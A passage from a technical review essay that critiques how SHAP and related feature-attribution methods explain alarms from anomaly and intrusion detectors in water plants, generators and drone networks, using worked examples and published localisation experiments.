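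Suppose a classifier has learned only the second rule, and outputs 1 for any record above 24 hours and 0 for the rest. If a tenth of the background records exceed 24 hours, the average output is 0.1. For a record of 28 hours, SHAP then attributes the remaining 0.9 to running time per day and exactly 0 to every other input. No generator can run for 28 hours in a day, so either the hour meter was faulty, a technician misread it, or someone entered the wrong date for a visit. The SHAP explanation is perfectly faithful to the classifier, but it would be the same in all three cases.

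Niyonkuru and colleagues use the same figure to illustrate how their system would work. When a record shows 28 hours of running time a day, SHAP identifies running time as the main contributor and the system automatically requests a site inspection. Checking the log first would make more sense. The paper describes SHAP as a way for operators to "pinpoint root causes", but here the explanation only repeats the rule that defined the anomaly.

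The SHAP values are also easy to misread. The mean value for running time per day was 12 for the CatBoost classifier, while the largest mean value for AdaBoost was 0.0175. The researchers interpreted the high values as "amplified sensitivity", but a probability cannot change by 12, so the two sets of values must be in different units. They also write that higher running times generally favour the normal class. But their plots show average absolute values, which cannot show which class a feature favours, and their own labelling rule assigns the highest running times to an anomaly class.

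Averaging attributions by site or by type of alarm may be more informative, since alarms with similar attributions may have a common origin. With AdaBoost, the second most influential input at the Makary site was the amount of fuel added, while at the Banyo site it was the amount of fuel at the previous visit. This difference might reflect different refuelling or record-keeping habits. But the team trained a separate classifier for each site, and Banyo supplied no more than 166 records, so the difference could also be due to chance.

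To learn about the generators themselves, the researchers would need labels from maintenance records. They could also remove the columns that define the current labels and see whether the classifiers still detect anything. As long as the labels come from the three rules, an operator can apply those rules directly and doesn't need a classifier or an explanation.

### Finding errors in a detector

SHAP is easier to trust when researchers use it to debug the detector, because they are then asking what the model responds to. *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, 2026), a study of communication between drones, gives two examples. It uses about 120,000 network traffic records, each labelled as normal or as one of four attacks. The best classifier was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees in which each new tree corrects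 the errors of the earlier ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, was 95% on test data.

In the first example, a column called FlowID, which only numbers the records, distorted the results of an earlier study. Zarkadis and Douligeris saw this from that study's feature importances and removed the column before training on the same data. If a dataset lists its attacks in blocks, a record's number can reveal its label, and a classifier that relies on the number will do well in the test and fail on live traffic. A ranking of the inputs exposes this problem, which test accuracy misses, but only if someone recognises that the top input should be irrelevant. The original LIME paper exposed a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words in newsgroup posts in the same way.

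The pair also removed inputs that were strongly correlated with others, leaving eight. The most influential for most classes were the share of packets dropped, the amount and rate of data received, and whether the traffic went to port 654. Removing correlated inputs makes the ranking easier to read, but a retained input may stand for several measurements. For instance, a high value for the rate of bytes received may partly reflect the packet rate, which the researchers discarded.

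The second example involves two attacks that the classifier often confused. In a blackhole attack, a compromised drone attracts traffic and discards it, and in a wormhole attack, attackers secretly relay traffic between distant parts of the network. Zarkadis and Douligeris examined a wormhole record that the classifier had labelled as a blackhole. Its delay, variation in delay and number of relays were all high, which is common in both attacks. The share of dropped packets suggested a blackhole, and only the destination port clearly suggested a wormhole.

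They then compared the data for the two classes without using SHAP, by calculating the Jensen-Shannon distance between them for each continuous input. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. It was 0.38 for the number of lost packets, so the two attacks overlap considerably on that input. This comparison makes the diagnosis more credible because it does not depend on whether the attributions are right. It also suggests that the detector needs a measurement that separates the two attacks better.

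They also found that a neural network made more errors than XGBoost and relied more on delay, variation in delay and the number of relays. Their conclusion that this reliance caused the extra errors has less support, because the two models differ in many other ways. Retraining the neural network without those three inputs would test it directly.

Explaining the 20,000 or so false alarms that Yar and colleagues found could also help with debugging. Their classifier raised an alarm at about 4% of the time steps in SWaT's record of purely normal operation, which would amount to nearly an hour of false alarms a day. The researchers report the probabilities that the classifier assigned but do not explain any of these alarms. Averaging SHAP values over them could show whether a few sensors or a particular operating condition accounted for most of the false alarms. An engineer could then recalibrate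 the sensors or add the missing condition to the training data.

SHAP can help with debugging only if researchers examine its output. In *Explainable AI-Driven Cyber Risk Analytics and Model Reliability Assessment for Intelligent Governance*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tried to explain network intrusion alarms for critical infrastructure using XGBoost and TreeSHAP, but their data, CICIDS2017, come from a testbed that imitates an ordinary company network. The methods section calls for SHAP values for the whole test set, but the results section contains none. The reported performance, 11 errors in 4,500 cases, is for a support vector machine, which is not in the methods section and which TreeSHAP cannot explain.

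Haque and colleagues nevertheless give an example of a helpful explanation, which attributes an alarm to a high data rate, large packets and traffic to port 80. These features come from charts of the traffic data. The charts show how attacks differ from normal traffic, but not whether the classifier uses those differences, which is what SHAP was meant to find out.

### Two attacks out of 31

Researchers usually choose which explanations to display. Oswal and colleagues discuss two of the 31 attacks they detected, and Yar and colleagues discuss one. If a method identified the right device in 15 of 31 cases, its developers would still have 15 good examples to choose from. Two successes would be weak evidence even if the researchers had picked the attacks at random, because a method that is right 22% of the time would get both right about one time in 20.

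Researchers usually judge the examples by whether they look plausible, which is an easy standard to meet. Someone who already knows which device the attackers targeted can make sense of a ranking that starts with that device, a neighbouring one, or equipment that reacted to the disturbance. Yar and colleagues counted both the targeted level sensors and the connected pumps as confirmation, without stating beforehand what would count as a failure. Niyonkuru and colleagues found running time and fuel consumption ranked highest, as they had expected, but the labels made that result almost inevitable.

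SWaT's attack records allow a stricter check because they list the devices the attackers manipulated. Franco de la Peña and colleagues used them to score every attack their detector caught. Fung and colleagues point out that earlier studies had evaluated attributions on only a few attacks, and they tested several methods systematically on SWaT and other data. The diesel generator study could not have done the same, because its records contain no independently confirmed fault.

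A simple comparison method would also help. For an autoencoder, the obvious choice is the list of raw reconstruction errors, which requires no extra computation. If that list already ranks AIT-202 first, 40 seconds of Kernel SHAP adds little for that attack. The extra computation is worthwhile when the list ranks a healthy device first and SHAP corrects the mistake. The comparison also has to count wrong explanations, because an operator who goes to a healthy pump loses time while the disturbance spreads. Oswal and Yar and their colleagues do not count such cases, so a plant manager cannot weigh the time saved by correct explanations against the time lost to wrong ones.

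## What the mathematics guarantees and where it breaks down

Unlike LIME, SHAP is backed by a theorem, which shows that Shapley values are the only way to divide a score among inputs while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, or axioms. But before the theorem applies, someone has to decide what the detector's score would be if some readings were missing, and that choice can change which device a maintenance crew is sent to.

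### What the axioms fix

As in the Shapley formula, v(S) is the score when the inputs in the set S have their alarm values and the others are absent. Two of the four standard axioms are properties already mentioned: the attributions add up to the difference between the alarm's score and the normal score (efficiency), and they can be added together when scores are (linearity). The other two are:

- symmetry: two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal attributions;
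- dummy: an input that never changes v gets zero.

Only the Shapley formula satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem uses different conditions. One is consistency, which means that an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every set.

The guarantee covers exact Shapley values, but software often approximates them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Kernel SHAP satisfies the axioms only in the limit of infinite samples, and with a finite sample, random error can break consistency. TreeSHAP's values can jump when a reading crosses a split in a tree.

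The axioms also do not define v. Treating a flow reading as absent could mean replacing it with the average flow, the flow an hour ago, or the flow that normally goes with the current valve position. Each choice creates a different game with its own unique Shapley values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, states the uniqueness result for "suitable choices" of v and notes that the choice substantially affects the attributions.

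The formula also weights every order of the inputs equally, which may not match how information arrives. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* illustrates this with medical tests, where equal weighting can underestimate the value that physical exams provide in practice. In a plant, disturbances spread in particular directions, and causal versions of Shapley values restrict the orders for that reason.

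### A stuck flow sensor

The earlier detector with one valve and one flow meter has the score (flow − 10 × valve opening)². The controller properly opens the valve from 0.5 to 0.9 and the real flow rises from 5 to 9, but the flow sensor has stuck at 5. The score is (5 − 9)² = 16, and the crew should replace the flow sensor. SHAP's attributions depend on the baseline, even though every baseline in the table is a normal state with a score of 0.

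| Baseline (valve, flow) | Score with only the valve at its alarm value | Score with only the flow at its alarm value | Valve's attribution | Flow sensor's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.9, 9 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.3, 3 | 36 | 4 | 24 | −8 |

With the baseline (0.5, 5), SHAP assigns all 16 to the healthy valve. The flow reading is the same in the baseline and the alarm, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. This will happen with any detector if the engineer takes the baseline from just before the alarm, because a stuck sensor's reading has not changed. With the baseline (0.9, 9), the flow sensor gets all 16. If the background data consist of these two observations, each device gets 8. With the baseline (0.3, 3), the broken flow sensor gets a negative value, as if it had made the alarm less likely.

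For any background data that follow the rule, the valve's attribution works out as

36 − 40 × (average valve opening in the background data)

and the flow sensor gets the rest of the 16. The two devices tie at an average opening of 0.7. Below that the valve ranks first, and above it the flow sensor does. The ranking therefore depends on how long the plant happened to run at each setting while someone was collecting the data. All the axioms hold in every case.

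No choice of baseline can solve this problem from the two readings alone. Suppose the valve is half open but its position sensor reports 0.9. The readings are again 0.9 and 5, but now the baseline (0.5, 5) leads to the right device. Choosing a baseline means assuming one reading is correct, and an engineer would need a further measurement, such as the level in a downstream tank, to check that assumption.

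Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, describe the same difficulty. They illustrate it with an anomaly equally far from two groups of normal observations. The whole attribution goes to one input or the other, depending on which group the anomaly is compared with, and they consider both answers valid. They propose clustering the normal data so that every operating mode is represented, and then using the normal observation nearest to the anomaly as the baseline.

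In the stuck-sensor example, suppose normal operation varies by about 0.2 in valve opening and 2 in flow. Measured in those units, the baselines (0.5, 5) and (0.9, 9) are equally far from the alarm. If the plant also runs at (0.7, 7), that state is closer than either, and using it as the baseline gives each device an attribution of 8, so the rule, though sensible, doesn't single out the flow sensor.

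Sipple and Youssef apply integrated gradients from a chosen baseline to the anomaly. They tested this method on a ventilation unit with a failing temperature sensor and an aircraft engine with a failing fuel pump. Technicians marked the readings that mattered for diagnosis, and the researchers measured how far each explanation was from those labels, averaged over all inputs. Their method's error was 7.5% on the ventilation unit and 6.0% on the engine, compared with 13.1% and 7.4% for SHAP and 13.8% and 12.8% for LIME.

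These errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. The labels for each anomaly add up to 1, so an explanation that gave every input zero would have an error of only 8.3% on the ventilation unit, which has 12 inputs, and 6.25% on the engine, which has 16. SHAP and LIME did worse than this, and integrated gradients did only slightly better. The comparison changed both the attribution method and the baseline, so we can't tell from it how much the choice of baseline helped.

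LIME needs no baseline, but it gives the crew no reason to check one device before the other. If it samples points symmetrically around the valve reading of 0.9 and the flow reading of 5, it finds slopes of 80 for the valve and −8 for the flow. Multiplying these by the normal spreads of 0.2 and 2 gives 16 and −16. The scaled slopes are equal in size for every alarm this detector can raise, because a typical change in either reading shifts the gap between the readings by the same amount.

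Slopes are even less useful for detectors built from trees. Gaudel and colleagues point out that the output of a random forest is constant over small regions, so its slope there is zero and a very local linear explanation gives every feature a coefficient of zero. The same applies to isolation forests. Widening the neighbourhood produces nonzero slopes, but they describe a larger region than the state that set off the alarm.

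### Explaining the prediction instead of the gap

An anomaly is often a gap between a predicted and an observed value. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) considers a model f that predicts a single quantity y from inputs x, such as a building's electricity use from the weather and the time of day. An engineer might try to explain an anomaly by applying SHAP or LIME to the gap f(x) − y instead of to f(x). Idé and Abe prove that the attributions are the same either way, whatever the observed value is, and therefore call LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients "deviation-agnostic".

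The proof for Shapley values takes one line. The observed value y is not among the inputs that share the credit, so it stays fixed while the software swaps inputs in and out. Adding input i to the set S therefore changes the gap by

[v(S ∪ {i}) − y] − [v(S) − y] = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where v is now the model's prediction. The observed value cancels. In LIME, subtracting y from every output shifts the constant of the fitted line and leaves its slopes unchanged. Integrated gradients depends only on the slopes of f, which subtracting a fixed number does not alter. Idé and Abe also show that Shapley values match integrated gradients, averaged over baselines, up to second-order terms, so the methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest.

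Suppose the detector predicts the flow as 10 times the valve opening, and an engineer uses SHAP to explain the prediction minus the reading. If the baseline opening is 0.5 and the current opening is 0.9, SHAP attributes 9 − 5 = 4 to the valve. This attribution is the same whether the flow meter reads 5 and there is an alarm, reads 9 and nothing is wrong, or reads 13 and the error is in the opposite direction.

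The proof works only if the score is the plain difference between prediction and observation. Most detectors for industrial plants square it, and then

(f − y)² = f² − 2yf + y²

By linearity, an input's Shapley value for the squared error (y − f)² is its value for f² minus 2y times its value for f, so it depends on the observed flow y. The valve's value is 56 − 8y, which is 16 for a stuck reading of 5 and −16 for a correct reading of 9. The result also doesn't apply directly to an autoencoder's total error, because each measured value is both an input and a target. Nor does it apply directly to an isolation forest, which doesn't predict measured values.

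Squaring the gap helps LIME less because, close to the alarm, the slope of the squared gap is the slope of f multiplied by 2(f − y), which is the same for every input. The observed value can make all the slopes larger or reverse their signs together, but it can't change which input ranks first. This limit doesn't apply to a score that adds up the squared gaps of many variables, since each gap gives a different weight to its own set of slopes. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to methods that explain one predicted value at a time. In the procedure of Antwarg and colleagues, for example, the measured value determines which inputs count as contributing to an error and which as offsetting it, but not the size of their SHAP values.

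Idé and Abe's alternative is likelihood compensation, which looks for a small correction to the inputs that would make the observed value likely under the model. The correction δ minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

where σ² is the typical squared error of the model near this observation. The λ term discourages large corrections and the ν term keeps most of them at zero. An engineer can read the result as an instruction, such as "this observation would have looked normal if input 3 had been lower by 0.4".

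Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) introduced likelihood compensation in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* and first tested it on a mathematical surface shaped like a sombrero. They gave one point an observed value above the surface, then gave the same point a value below it. SHAP and LIME returned the same attributions both times, as the proof requires. Likelihood compensation distinguished the two cases because the point has to move in opposite directions along the slope to match the two values.

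The team also applied likelihood compensation to an office building in India, using one month of hourly data with 12 inputs. Electricity use was abnormal around 19 October, a Thursday. Likelihood compensation highlighted the time of day and the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays, which suggested that these weekdays looked like a weekend. The 19th was a national holiday, and the model had no holiday calendar. LIME showed little beyond the ordinary weekly pattern, and the team could not run SHAP because they lacked the background data it needs. The likelihood compensation result is useful because it directs attention away from the equipment and towards the model, but it is a single case, and someone still had to recognise the holiday.

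The methods disagree less in practice than the theorem might suggest. Idé and Abe compared them on the five largest outliers in each of three public datasets, using likelihood compensation as the reference. On average, LIME shared 80% to 100% of likelihood compensation's top quarter of inputs, and Shapley values shared 67% to 80%. However, the signs often differed, which matters to someone deciding whether a reading is too high or too low. The datasets contain no known faults, so the comparison does not show which method is right.

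Likelihood compensation also fails on the stuck sensor. With small penalties, its correction lowers the valve opening by about 0.4, because the method treats the observed flow as correct apart from ordinary noise. Idé and Abe acknowledge this limitation and argue that when y is badly wrong, the problem is ill-posed for every attribution method. A water plant operator cannot ignore that case, since a falsified or broken sensor may be what set off the alarm.

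### Correlated sensors and impossible combinations

Kernel SHAP usually treats the inputs as independent, which yields marginal Shapley values and can create states the plant never enters. The simple formula for the valve and flow meter still gives a meaningful score in such a state, but a neural network has not been trained on such states, so its output may be arbitrary. Part of the attribution then describes how the network behaves in situations that cannot occur.

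Conditional Shapley values, Lundberg and Lee's original version, avoid such states by filling in values that fit the known readings. In the stuck-sensor example, either reading alone implies a score of 0. Only the two together produce 16, which is split equally, so each gets 8. This result no longer depends on how long the plant ran at each setting. The equal split also reflects the fact that nobody can tell from the readings which device is wrong.

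The drawback is that conditional values can give credit to an input the detector ignores. Suppose a tank has two pressure gauges that always agree and normally read about 4 bar, and a detector computes its score as (gauge 1 − 4)². If both gauges rise to 7 bar, the score is 9. Marginal values give all 9 to gauge 1. Conditional values give each gauge about 4.5, because knowing either reading is enough to know the other. That split would be fine for an operator looking for the part of the plant with high pressure, but it would mislead an engineer debugging the detector, because disconnecting gauge 2 would not affect the score.

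Even an engineer who settles on one definition may not get a reproducible ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable. The proof uses the Rashomon property, which means that equally accurate models can rely on interchangeable inputs to different degrees, so their faithful rankings differ. In a simulation with two correlated inputs of equal effect, their order flipped in nearly 50% of comparisons. When one input had three times the effect of the other, the order never flipped.

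The theorem also covers conditional Shapley values, so switching to them does not help when two inputs have equal effects. The simulation is weaker evidence for this, because the software's "interventional" setting does not compute exact conditional values. The result is a reason to report a plant's duplicate sensors as a group, since their order within the group may change the next time someone trains the detector.

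### How an autoencoder spreads one bad reading

Correlation causes another problem in detectors that reconstruct their inputs, because one false reading can distort the reconstructed values for healthy sensors. Suppose sensor A normally reads twice as much as sensor B, and a linear autoencoder replaces each pair of readings with the nearest pair that follows this rule. The true values are 20 and 10, but A fails and reads 30.

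The nearest pair to (30, 10) that follows the rule is (28, 14), so sensor A's error is 2 and sensor B's is 4. After squaring, the broken sensor, A, accounts for 4 of the total 20, and the healthy sensor, B, for 16. An operator who ranked the sensors by reconstruction error would check the healthy one first. The autoencoder has adjusted mostly to A's false value because A has larger swings and so more influence on the reconstruction.

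Engineers usually rescale their data so that all sensors vary by similar amounts, which reduces the problem. If n rescaled sensors all track the same quantity, the autoencoder reconstructs each reading as the average of all n, and a broken sensor accounts for 1 − 1/n of the total squared error. That is half for two sensors and 90% for ten, so raw errors are a better guide where the plant has many sensors measuring the same quantity. A deep autoencoder does not simply average its inputs, so it is harder to predict how the error will spread across sensors. In a forecasting detector, a false reading can also affect later predictions for as long as it stays in the input window.

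SHAP can correct this mistake if the baseline is right. If the baseline is the plant's true state, (20, 10), only A's reading differs from it, and SHAP assigns all 20 points of the total error to A. This is the best argument for explaining the total error instead of listing the raw errors. But (30, 15) is also a normal state, and with that baseline only B's reading differs, so SHAP assigns all 20 points to B. The engineer therefore needs a baseline close to the state the plant would have been in without the fault, which is hard to identify from faulty readings.

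### Predicting how the detector will behave

The failures so far concern what an attribution implies about the plant. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) show that attributions can also fail as a guide to the detector itself. Their results cover any method that is complete (another name for efficient) and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets credit for its own function.

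Suppose a detector's score depends only on the valve opening and is 0 at the baseline of 0.5 and 16 at the alarm value of 0.9. Completeness requires the valve's attribution to be 16. If the score rises steadily between the two points, closing the valve slightly would lower it. If the score instead climbs to 25 at an opening of 0.8 and falls back to 16 at 0.9, closing the valve slightly would raise it. The attribution is 16 in both cases, so an operator cannot tell from it which way the score will move.

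Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem extends this to many inputs. For any rule that uses the attributions to infer whether the output rises or falls as an input changes near the observation, there are models on which the rule does no better than random guessing. This means that its accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases add up to at most 1. The theorem requires a model class flexible enough to contain functions that bend in this way. Neural networks easily meet that condition, but linear models do not.

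The theorem describes the worst case. It does not establish how often detectors trained on real plant data behave this way, and an attribution may be a good guide when the detector is smooth and the baseline is nearby. LIME falls outside the theorem because its coefficients need not add up to the output. For very small input changes, a well-estimated slope directly shows how the output responds.

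For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. An engineer who wants to know whether the alarm would clear if the flow reading returned to 9 can enter 9 into the detector and check the score. This takes one run, compared with thousands for Kernel SHAP, but it predicts only the alarm's response, not the plant's.

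### Credit for inputs the alarm does not need

A separate line of criticism uses logic to decide which inputs matter. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee a model's output whatever the other inputs are, and which lose that guarantee if any input is removed. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They show that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for irrelevant inputs and zero for relevant ones.

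One of their examples, with the output reversed, can be read as a plant alarm. A selector switch determines which of two pumps is in use, and the alarm goes off when that pump has low pressure. In this case, pump 1 is in use and its pressure is low, while pump 2's pressure is normal. The selector position and pump 1's low pressure guarantee the alarm, so pump 2's pressure is irrelevant. If all eight combinations of the three inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 3/8 for pump 1's pressure, 1/4 for the selector and −1/8 for pump 2's pressure. They add up to 1/2, the difference between the alarm's output of 1 and the average output of 1/2.

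Pump 2 gets a nonzero value because the formula includes orders in which its pressure comes before the selector. Before the selector is known, pump 2 might be the one in use, so its normal pressure makes an alarm less likely. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the misleading scores to this part of the method, which counts sets of inputs that could not serve as explanations.

The ranking in this example is still reasonable, since both relevant inputs have larger values than pump 2. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no inputs, there are functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on small models and found that the two almost never ranked the inputs in the same order.

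The original argument assumes yes-or-no inputs and treats every combination of them as equally likely, which is far from how a plant behaves. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the example models are too simple by arguing that exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for complex models and that the many small counterexamples are evidence enough. The counterexamples establish that Shapley values cannot guarantee relevance in this logical sense, but they don't show how often a detector with 51 continuous readings would produce a misleading ranking. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the frequency of such counterexamples to further research.

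A more basic objection concerns the definition of relevance. Pump 2's pressure does change v for some sets, so its nonzero value is consistent with the dummy axiom. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of how much individual facts contribute to the answers of database queries, interprets the counterexamples as violations of a different axiom, which gives zero to any input that belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The paper presents that axiom as very natural for database queries. Whether it suits an alarm depends on what the operator wants to know. An operator can ignore pump 2 when asking which readings were enough to set off the alarm, but has some reason to include it when asking what made the alarm more or less likely than usual.

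*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both criticise SHAP scores but keep Shapley's formula and change the game, the function v that assigns a value to each set of features S. For example, if v(S) is 1 when S guarantees the alarm and 0 otherwise, the selector and pump 1's pressure each get 1/2 and pump 2's pressure gets 0. *The Explanation Game* still argues for giving up existing SHAP scores where rigour is paramount.

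Such repairs require heavy computation, because proving that a set of readings guarantees an alarm means showing that no combination of values for the other readings would prevent it. According to *Shapley Revisited*, even counting the minimal sets is probably intractable for almost any interesting class of models. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still see logic-based methods as the right direction for high-stakes uses, where a misleading explanation does the most harm.

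Defenders of SHAP can accept much of this mathematics and still use the method. The newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues against "explainability perfectionism", which in its extreme form holds that nobody should rely on an explanation method unless its target is perfectly defined. The post agrees that no perfect attribution method exists, but treats this and similar criticisms mostly as guidance for research.

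That defence is reasonable when the user knows which comparison SHAP has made. In the stuck-sensor example, it is true that the valve reading accounts for the whole increase in the score compared with the plant's state before the valve opened. An engineer testing the detector could use that fact, but it would be a poor reason to send someone to repair the valve.

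## Experiments in which the manipulated component is known

The stuck flow sensor shows that a crew relying on SHAP can end up at a healthy valve, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. Researchers can estimate the frequency by falsifying a reading or a command, letting the plant react, and checking how high an explanation ranks the component they chose. Fung and colleagues did this for 156 manipulations in two water systems and a simulated chemical plant. At the moment of the alarm, SHAP located the manipulated component less accurately than a plain list of the detector's errors.

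### What the test measures

Researchers can tell from the record of an attack which component the attackers manipulated, but not which readings the detector responded to. These experiments therefore measure localisation accuracy, and a result can be good or bad for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

A faithful explanation can rank the falsified component low when the detector responds to the plant's reaction, as in the attack on the purified-water sensor. A high rank may only reflect how far the false reading is from normal. Ranking the readings by that distance would show how much of SHAP's success comes from it alone. Fung and colleagues instead compare SHAP with the detector's errors, which is more practical because a forecasting detector already computes them.

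*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows that the two kinds of accuracy can favour different methods. It used industrial sound recordings in which people had marked the intervals when something went wrong, such as a board breaking. GradSHAP, a version of SHAP that uses a neural network's gradients, described the detector more faithfully than some rival methods but marked the abnormal intervals less precisely. A simple map of the reconstruction errors was the most reliable on both measures taken together. The task was to locate an event in time, not a component in a plant, so only the general point applies to plants.

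### The manipulations and the detectors

Of the 156 manipulations, 67 come from the recorded attacks on SWaT and WADI, and Fung and colleagues created the other 89 in the Tennessee Eastman simulator. They measured a manipulation's size as the number of standard deviations between the most extreme false value and the component's normal average. If a tank level averages 500 mm with a standard deviation of 100 mm, a false reading of 800 mm has a size of 3. In the water systems, the sizes ranged from 0.06, well inside normal operation, to 91. In the simulator, they used sizes of 2, 3 and 5.

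They trained five kinds of detector on normal data. Three are neural networks that forecast the variables: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns in time, and two recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), which carry information forward from step to step. The other two are simpler and treat each variable separately. AR forecasts a variable from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far a variable's recent behavior departs from the patterns of normal operation.

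The team also adapted eight attribution methods to the neural networks. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA use altered copies of the input. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models, so it can approximate a more complicated detector. A counterfactual method swaps one variable at a time between its alarm value and its normal average, then records the change in the error. The remaining four methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the error changes with each reading. The simplest, the saliency map, multiplies each reading by its gradient.

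### How well the raw errors do

Before testing the attribution methods, Fung and colleagues ranked the variables by raw error at the first time step that set off an alarm. A lower AvgRank is better, and a random order would give about 0.5.

| Detector | Manipulations detected (of 156) | Right component ranked first | Right component in the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
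| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

An AvgRank of 0.187 corresponds to ninth or tenth place in a plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The CNN ranked the right component first most often, but the GRU had the better average because AvgRank rises sharply when the right component ranks near the bottom. A crew with time to check only one device would therefore prefer the CNN, though the GRU might be better for a crew that can work through a longer list.

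These percentages cover only the manipulations that caused an alarm. The CNN missed 53 others. Of all 156 manipulations, only 40 (26%) both caused an alarm and had the right component ranked first.

The two simpler detectors, AR and PASAD, caught more manipulations than most of the neural networks but located them much less well. Fung and colleagues suggest that this is because AR and PASAD ignore the relations between variables, so any device that responds to a manipulation looks as abnormal as the manipulated one. Their looser threshold may also contribute. One in 200 normal time steps exceeds it, and an attack counts as detected if any time step within it does. A seven-minute attack on SWaT contains 420 time steps, so on average about two would exceed the threshold even if the attack had no effect. False alarms usually come in clusters, so many attacks would contain none, but some detections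 could still be coincidences, and in those cases no ranking of the errors could be expected to find the attacked device.

Fung and colleagues trace earlier, more encouraging reports to two studies. Kravchik and Shabtai evaluated only ten of the 32 attacks in the SWaT dataset, and found the attacked component among a CNN's few largest errors in eight of them. Hwang and Lee used SHAP with an LSTM and reported success on two attacks.

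In the larger experiment, the manipulated component was among the five with the largest CNN errors in 57% of detected cases. A method with that success rate would get at least eight out of ten attacks right about 12% of the time, even if nobody had selected the attacks.

### SHAP at the moment of the alarm

SHAP was less accurate than raw errors with all three neural networks, even though it can trace a large error in one variable to a misleading reading in another. Its AvgRank at the time of the alarm was 0.224 for the CNN, 0.193 for the GRU and 0.214 for the LSTM, compared with 0.187, 0.141 and 0.171 for the raw errors. Saliency maps and LEMNA were less accurate still, with scores between 0.221 and 0.257.

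Much of the difference depends on when the alarm occurs. The network forecasts each state from the previous 50 time steps, and SHAP can assign credit only to those earlier readings. If the alarm comes at the first step of an attack, the readings from all 50 steps are genuine, so there is no false reading for SHAP to identify. After ten steps, 40 of the 50 are still genuine. If the alarm comes much later, the whole window falls within the attack, but by then other devices have reacted and their readings also look abnormal.

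Fung and colleagues grouped the alarms by time since the manipulation began. The results for the CNN follow, with the number of cases in brackets.

| Ranking method | Alarm within 50 steps (52) | Alarm after 50 to 99 steps (10) | Alarm after 100 steps or more (41) | All alarms (103) | Same attacks, window moved to the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.253 | 0.228 | 0.095 | 0.187 | 0.164 |
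| Saliency map | 0.304 | 0.145 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.164 |
| SHAP | 0.279 | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.167 |
| LEMNA | 0.388 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0.112 |

SHAP was the most accurate method for alarms raised 50 to 99 steps after the manipulation started, when the window contains the manipulation but fewer of its later effects. It did even better with the GRU in that period, with an AvgRank of 0.071. However, only 10 of the CNN's alarms and 12 of the GRU's came in this period, so a few more cases could easily change the averages. Half of the CNN's alarms came earlier, when SHAP's AvgRank was 0.279.

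Genuine readings in the window explain why SHAP and LEMNA do poorly on early alarms, but not why the raw errors do too. A falsified sensor's raw error measures how far its current, false reading is from the forecast, so it should be largest just after the falsification begins. Some early alarms may have had little to do with the manipulation. In the water systems, the attacks followed one another, and a score that was still high from the last attack would count as an immediate detection of the next. Any method's ranking for such an alarm would tend to point to the wrong device.

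For the experiment in the last column of the table, the team ignored the time of the alarm and chose the window that begins exactly when the manipulation does. LEMNA improved the most, from 0.246 to 0.112. Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods beat raw errors under this condition, but for the attacks that the detectors caught, this is clear only for LEMNA. SHAP did about as well as raw errors, with 0.167 against 0.164 for the CNN, 0.139 against 0.146 for the GRU and 0.171 against 0.177 for the LSTM.

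An operator also can't meet this condition during an incident, because nobody knows yet when the attack began. With the LSTM, SHAP scored 0.171 at this ideal time, the same score that the raw errors achieved at the time of the alarm without that knowledge.

The team's software guide includes results for a single attack on SWaT that show how much timing can matter. The saliency map ranked the attacked device 15th at the alarm, but the device's average rank over 150 time steps was 1.31. The raw errors ranked it third at the alarm and 13.98 on average. SHAP ranked it 15th at the alarm and did no better over time, with an average of 16.43. An operator who looked only at the first ranking would have judged the saliency map useless and the raw errors good, but might well have concluded the opposite a minute or two later.

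### Attacks that set off no alarm

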